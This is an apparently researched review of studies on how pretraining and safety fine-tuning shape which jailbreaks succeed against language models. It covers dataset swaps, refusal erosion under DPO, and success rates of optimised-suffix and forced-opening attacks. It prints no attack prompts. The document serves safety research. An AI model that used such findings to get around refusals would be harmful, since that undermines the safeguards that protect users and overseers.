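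The pretraining run was still detectable after the safety data changed. The researchers compared the profile of each of the 12 models with new safety data to those of models from all 75 pretraining runs with the old data, and the closest match always came from the model's own run. But the margins were thin. The average correlation (before the correction for noise) was 0.530 for the right run and 0.501 for the best wrong one. With 50 random prompts instead of all of them, the closest match came from the right run only 14% of the time, compared with 98% when the safety data was the same.

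The best wrong match was never a run that shared the model's corpus. This is weak evidence that sharing a corpus has no effect once the refusals differ, because only two of the 74 other runs shared each model's corpus. We would expect about 0.3 such matches in 12 by chance.

### Jailbreaks that resemble the safety data

Almost all of the drop comes from WildJailbreak. Copies of one run with different safety data correlated at only 0.390 on WildJailbreak prompts, but at 0.821 on the HarmBench templates, slightly above the 0.773 for separate runs with the same safety data.

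The researchers also removed the WildJailbreak dataset and tested on its evaluation prompts, which are different from its training prompts but belong to the same collection. The original models had trained on nearly 50,000 rows from it, and the new models had trained on none in SFT. A change in which WildJailbreak prompts worked is therefore unsurprising, and the researchers give the missing training data as a likely explanation.

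This is still an effect of safety data, as the shared-safety-training explanation predicts. Two developers who both train on WildJailbreak should leave similar gaps among prompts like those in WildJailbreak. But the overall figure of 0.558 depends heavily on the test prompts, 62% of which came from WildJailbreak. A test set made only of HarmBench templates would have led to a different conclusion about whether the run or the safety data matters more.

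The HarmBench result probably understates the effect of safety data on attack templates in general. To avoid testing models on prompts they had seen, the researchers removed 18 of 114 templates that each had at least one prompt overlapping with the post-training data. This also removed the templates that Tülu 3's safety data covered most directly, where a change of safety data might have made the largest difference.

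On the remaining templates, models that shared safety data still had a higher average correlation (0.741) than models that shared a corpus (0.684). The gap is only 0.057, and the averages come from different sets of models, so this is at most modest support for the shared-safety-training explanation. A test set drawn partly from PKU-SafeRLHF or the Nemotron data would show whether models also diverge on prompts that resemble the new refusals.

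### Who wrote the refusals

Replacing one safety dataset with another changes less of the safety training if both contain the same prompts or answers from the same model. The five replacement datasets come from about three teams. NVIDIA made two, Ji and colleagues made PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and Anthropic made HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues counted the rows from each dataset but didn't trace each row to the person or model that wrote it.

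*WildGuard* (2024) describes WildGuardTrain, the training part of WildGuardMix, as 86,759 items from four sources: synthetic direct requests, synthetic adversarial prompts, real conversations between users and language models, and existing data written by annotators. Only 37,976 of the items include a response. The WildGuard classifier, the judge in the swap experiment, was trained on this collection, and Tülu 3 took 50,000 of its safety rows from WildGuardMix. The judge therefore shared training data with one of the two sets of models it was judging, which is a reason to take the hand-labelled checks seriously.

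NVIDIA's reports show that it reuses safety prompts across releases. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists four sources of safety prompts: Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, HarmfulTasks, RedTeam2K and a set from the company Gretel. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) took its 4,000 safety examples from the data for another model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and lists the same four sources for their prompts. A reader who saw only the names of the models' datasets would probably count them as separate. NVIDIA also hosts the first of the four sources under a different name, Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0. Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2, which supplied over a third of the replacement rows, may include these prompts too, but confirming that would require matching the rows.

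Safety datasets with different prompts can also have refusals that come from the same source. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes placing safe wrappers around unsafe prompts to teach refusals, then filtering the responses with a safety classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a written response policy. For each prompt, a short reasoning trace sets out why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply, and this guides the final response. If a developer applied such a policy to two unrelated sets of prompts, models trained on either set would learn much the same idea of what to refuse and how.

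Other developers train on refusals written by a finished chat model. *ClimateGPT* (2024), which describes a model for questions about climate change, reports that the model's instruction data contained too few refusals to make it safe. Writing safe answers to offensive prompts can distress annotators, so the developers had Llama 2 Chat 70B answer the roughly 1,000 prompts in Do-Not-Answer, a public dataset. ClimateGPT therefore learned some of its refusals from Meta's model, much as Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers.

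The claim that synthetic safety data makes models share jailbreaks is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify what the models' data has in common. Two models may have trained on the same prompts with answers from different models, in which case both would miss the requests that the prompts left out. Or they may have trained on different prompts answered by one model, in which case they may copy that model's way of judging which requests are harmful, including its mistakes. To separate these effects, researchers could have two models each answer the same two unrelated sets of prompts, then train a copy of one base model on each of the four resulting datasets.

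If Tülu 3's safety data and its replacement share some prompts or a generating model, the models trained on them should be more alike. Such overlap can't explain the low correlation on WildJailbreak, which might have been even lower with fully independent datasets. But it could account for some of the high correlation (0.821) on HarmBench templates. So could the unchanged DPO stage and the 755,338 ordinary SFT rows, since Angell and colleagues found that even copying harmless answers can increase transfer. These possibilities weaken the HarmBench result as evidence for the influence of the pretraining run.

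### Swapping datasets between two base models

The models in the swap all had the same architecture, and their corpora overlapped. Itzhak and colleagues used two base models that differed much more, Ai2's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, for their cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models.

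Each model was tested for 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a budget or other resource to allocate. The other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the irrelevant number raises the answer, the model gets a positive score, up to a maximum of 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the answer moved the other way.

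The researchers chose OLMo and T5 partly because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One was a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Averaged over seeds, OLMo scored −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan. The corresponding scores for T5 were 0.08 and 0.10. Each base model's score had the same sign whichever dataset it was trained on, although T5's scores were close to zero.

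Itzhak and colleagues compared all the biases at once by treating each model's scores as a vector and testing whether models clustered by base model or by instruction data. One of their three standard measures was the silhouette score. If a model's average distance to the others in its group is *a* and its average distance to the other group is *b*, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The score for a grouping is the average silhouette over all models. A score of 1 would mean the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they hardly differ.

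The table compares four ways of dividing the models into groups. The last row uses k-means, an algorithm that divides the models into two groups without information about how they were trained. The second and third columns of scores use a separate score for each scenario in which the researchers tested a bias.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
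|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model gave the higher score in every case. For OLMo and T5, this grouping was statistically significant with either kind of score, while grouping by instruction data was significant only when scored by scenario. But even a score of 0.104 is a weak separation. Models with the same base were an average distance of 1.183 apart, only about 11% closer than models with different bases, which averaged 1.327.

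Training noise probably hides some of the structure. After training on Tulu-2, OLMo's scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with three different seeds. Averaged over seeds, the results correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the gap between the results and the original models may come from shortcuts in the fine-tuning, which used LoRA and reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

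The last column comes from six models that other groups made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on shared ChatGPT conversations. This check helps with one of the main problems in the first experiment, where OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data. T5 processes the input with one network and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. Llama 2 and Mistral have much more similar architectures, and the models fine-tuned from them still clustered by base model. But there were only six of these models, the researchers didn't control how they were trained, and the paper marks none of these scores as significant.

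These results are only suggestive about jailbreaks. Each base model came from a single pretraining run, so its influence could come from the corpus, the run, the architecture or all three. Developers write safety data specifically to change what a model refuses, whereas nobody wrote Tulu-2 or Flan to teach a model how strongly to react to an irrelevant number, so we should expect safety data to influence refusals more than general instruction data influences cognitive biases. The swap by Chang and colleagues fits that expectation on WildJailbreak, where the safety data mattered far more than the run. On the HarmBench templates, the base model had slightly more influence than the safety data, which is closer to what Itzhak and colleagues found.

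### Cross-tuning for refusal

The safety-data swap is close to cross-tuning, since it trained several separately pretrained models on two sets of refusals each. It is hard to find studies that do this with base models from different families and then compare which jailbreaks work.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used a similar design. It trained models, including Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, on safety datasets of different sizes, up to about 7,700 examples. Refusals survived later fine-tuning better when the safety data was less similar to the fine-tuning data. This is further evidence that the choice of safety examples matters even when the base model stays the same. But the experiment measured the average harmfulness of each model's answers, so it can't show whether two models gave harmful answers to the same prompts.

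*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* likewise applied the same kinds of safety training to two models, but it selected the training prompts separately for each. Comparing the two models therefore couldn't separate the effect of the safety data from the effect of the base model.

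## Six models that differ only in their last pretraining text

Chang and colleagues left the DPO stage unchanged when they swapped the safety data, but the same DPO stage can affect two models differently depending on what they learned earlier. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text. The models refused harmful requests about equally often after SFT, but their refusal rates were clearly different after the same DPO stage.

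Pretraining and post-training can therefore interact, which makes it harder to say how much of a shared weakness comes from each.

### One checkpoint, six endings

Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and pretrained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. They call these 500 million tokens the final window. Two branches were trained on web pages selected by different filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. The other four were each trained on mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, normative prose (writing about values and how AI models should behave), or safety text. The safety text consists of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

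All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which teach refusal. The DPO stage used 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that favours helpful answers. The models refused less often after DPO, although it wasn't meant to change refusals.

Unlike Chang and colleagues' work, this experiment can't measure how much full pretraining runs differ, because the branches share almost all of their pretraining. The researchers repeated only SFT, DPO and the evaluation with three random seeds, so we don't know how much two branches would differ if they were trained separately on the same final window.

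### How much refusal each branch lost

Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses after SFT minus the percentage it refuses after DPO. A branch's protection is the erosion of the FineWeb-Edu branch (the web branch) minus its own erosion.

The web branch refused 89.5% of requests after SFT and 57.3% after DPO, a loss of 32.2 percentage points. The safety-text branch fell from 88.2% to 64.2%, a loss of 24.0 points, so its protection is 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points. A higher starting rate can't explain its higher final rate, because it started 1.3 points below the web branch.

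The table gives the erosion on each set of test requests, in percentage points. The researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

| Test requests | Web branch | Safety-text branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The three tests count equally in the average, so XSTest supplies about two-thirds of the protection with only about 200 prompts.

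The evidence that all six branches matched after SFT is less convincing. No branch differed significantly from the safety-text branch, but three seeds are too few to detect small differences. A test across all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, just above the 5% significance threshold for six groups of three seeds. The branches probably differed a little after SFT, though much less than after DPO, when the statistic was 16.4.

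The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of each answer. The WildGuard classifier agreed with this method on 97–99% of answers. But when they used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the two branches. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless prompts, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse. Counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak might therefore show a difference between these models that would not appear if success required a harmful answer.

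### The kind of text and its position

DCLM-Baseline and mathematics gave no protection. Normative prose helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. The normative prose contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so exposure to refusal language alone probably doesn't explain why the safety-text branch kept its refusals.

The effect of synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, this branch's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from that of the safety-text branch. So text that nobody chose for its safety content can have a similar effect on some tests. Ordinary web text also helped a little. A copy that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points during DPO, 5.6 more than the web branch.

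Lu and colleagues then trained two more branches on both DCLM-Baseline and the safety text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, erosion was 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. With the safety text first, it was 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. Putting the safety text last reduced erosion by 15 points on average. A pretraining data recipe lists sources and proportions but not the order of the text, so two models with the same recipe can still respond differently to DPO.

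### Reinforcement learning, a second model and longer pretraining

The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. They rewarded the web and safety-text branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Since both branches learned as much arithmetic, the safety-text branch didn't keep more of its refusals by learning less.

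The preference data affected the size of the gap. When the researchers ran DPO on a smaller set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, the web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety-text branch lost 6.8.

They also repeated the main comparison on Pythia 1B, another open model, from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens. These branches were less well matched after SFT, when the web branch refused 84.3% of requests and the safety-text branch 79.6%. After DPO, the rates were 59.0% and 69.1%, losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points. The safety-text branch's lower start can't explain the result, because although it had less refusal to lose, it still refused more often than the web branch after DPO.

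The effect shrank when the final window was a smaller share of pretraining. Before removing overlapping test prompts, the researchers measured 9.1 points of protection at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where the window was about 1% of the text already used in training. At 504 billion tokens, where it was about 0.1%, protection fell to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At about 4 trillion tokens, it was 0.5 points.

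An older checkpoint might simply be harder to change, so they also shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, while one of 5 million gave almost none. If protection depends on safety text's share of pretraining, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of it to reach 1%. A small difference in the final pretraining text of two large models probably wouldn't have this effect.

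### Why the contributions need not add up

Ending pretraining on safety text instead of web text lowered refusal by 1.3 points when measured after SFT but raised it by 6.9 points when measured after DPO. If the effects of pretraining and post-training simply added up, the safety text would have the same effect at both stages. The 8.2-point difference comes from the combination of the final pretraining window and DPO, much like the gain from sharing both corpus and safety data in the invented case where the two interact.

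DPO's effect also differs between the branches when measured in odds instead of percentages. It divided the odds of refusal by about 6.4 in the web branch and by about 4.2 in the safety-text branch.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related reversal with toxic text. The researchers pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. More 4chan text made the base models' output more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, models pretrained with some 4chan text became less toxic than the one with none. A developer who planned to use steering could therefore choose the wrong corpus by comparing only the base models.

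A researcher who tested Lu and colleagues' models only after SFT would have concluded that the final pretraining window hardly mattered. Two developers could use the same SFT and DPO data and still end up with models that refuse at different rates, which is a problem for a simple version of the shared-safety-training explanation. But this doesn't show that shared pretraining text explains transfer, because most of the difference between the models appeared only after post-training.

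The study also doesn't test transfer. Lu and colleagues used plain harmful requests and reported how often each branch refused them, not whether the branches failed on the same ones. To test transfer, researchers could give both branches the same jailbreak prompts and correlate their vulnerability profiles before and after DPO.

### When safety data counts as pretraining data

Lu and colleagues built their safety text partly from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues used the same three sources in their replacement safety data for SFT. Closely related material therefore counts as pretraining data in one experiment and safety data in the other.

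The training still differs, because a model in pretraining learns to predict whole documents rather than just an assistant's answers. But the protection is at best weak evidence about ordinary web text, because two developers' web corpora are unlikely to differ by a block of unsafe drafts and critiques at the end. We could as easily describe the experiment as moving some safety training before SFT.

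In midtraining, a model trains on specially written documents between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the effects last. In one study they persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear after the model learned to reason before answering. The interaction that Lu and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to other kinds of post-training.

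### Safety text throughout pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added safety text to much more of pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, they rewrote harmful web pages to explain their dangers and turned the worst of them into refusals and moral lessons. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on this material and compared them with a model pretrained on the raw pages. All the models received nearly identical instruction tuning, which included refusals.

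After instruction tuning, all the models gave harmful answers at similarly low rates. The researchers then fine-tuned them on maths problems, and the effect of their different pretraining became much clearer, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The rate rose to 38.8% for the model pretrained on raw pages, but only to 20.0% for the one pretrained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. It was 8.4% for the model trained with the full method, which also tagged harmful passages so that the model could avoid producing similar text. Removing harmful pages without replacing them resulted in a rate of 43.8%, higher than for the model pretrained on raw pages.

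These tests mostly used plain harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also searched for optimised suffixes on each model. They kept the data sources and post-training fixed but introduced the safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the timing did not noticeably change how often the suffixes worked. With a decoding method that uses the harmfulness tags, however, starting after 20% or 60% made the models more robust.

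Models that started training on safety material later also trained on less of it, so timing and amount changed together. The result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding about order, because every model trained on safety material continued training on it until the end of pretraining. But it suggests that refusals that survive further fine-tuning may not survive a suffix attack.

*Beyond Safe Data* gives the most direct evidence that pretraining and post-training interact to affect jailbreak results. It inserts a short verdict after each passage, marking it safe or unsafe. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same web corpus with and without these verdicts, then fine-tuned the models on the same kind of data, again with and without verdicts. The table shows how often attacks produced an unsafe answer. The last column is for an attack that forces the model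 to begin with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in SFT | Suffixes, AdvBench | Suffixes, DirectHarm4 | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.7% | 21.2% | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 60.2% | 22.4% | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The effect of adding verdicts to pretraining depended on whether SFT also contained them. When SFT contained none, adding them to pretraining raised the success rate of suffix attacks on AdvBench by about 24 points and hardly affected the other two attacks. When SFT did contain them, adding them to pretraining made all three attacks less successful.

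The method makes some interaction likely. A model trained this way stops its answer when it writes an "unsafe" verdict, but SFT without verdicts teaches it to answer without writing one. Two ordinary web corpora might interact much less with a developer's refusals. The researchers optimised the suffixes on the model under attack, so the table shows how easily each model breaks. To measure transfer, they would need to test the suffixes found on each model against the other three.
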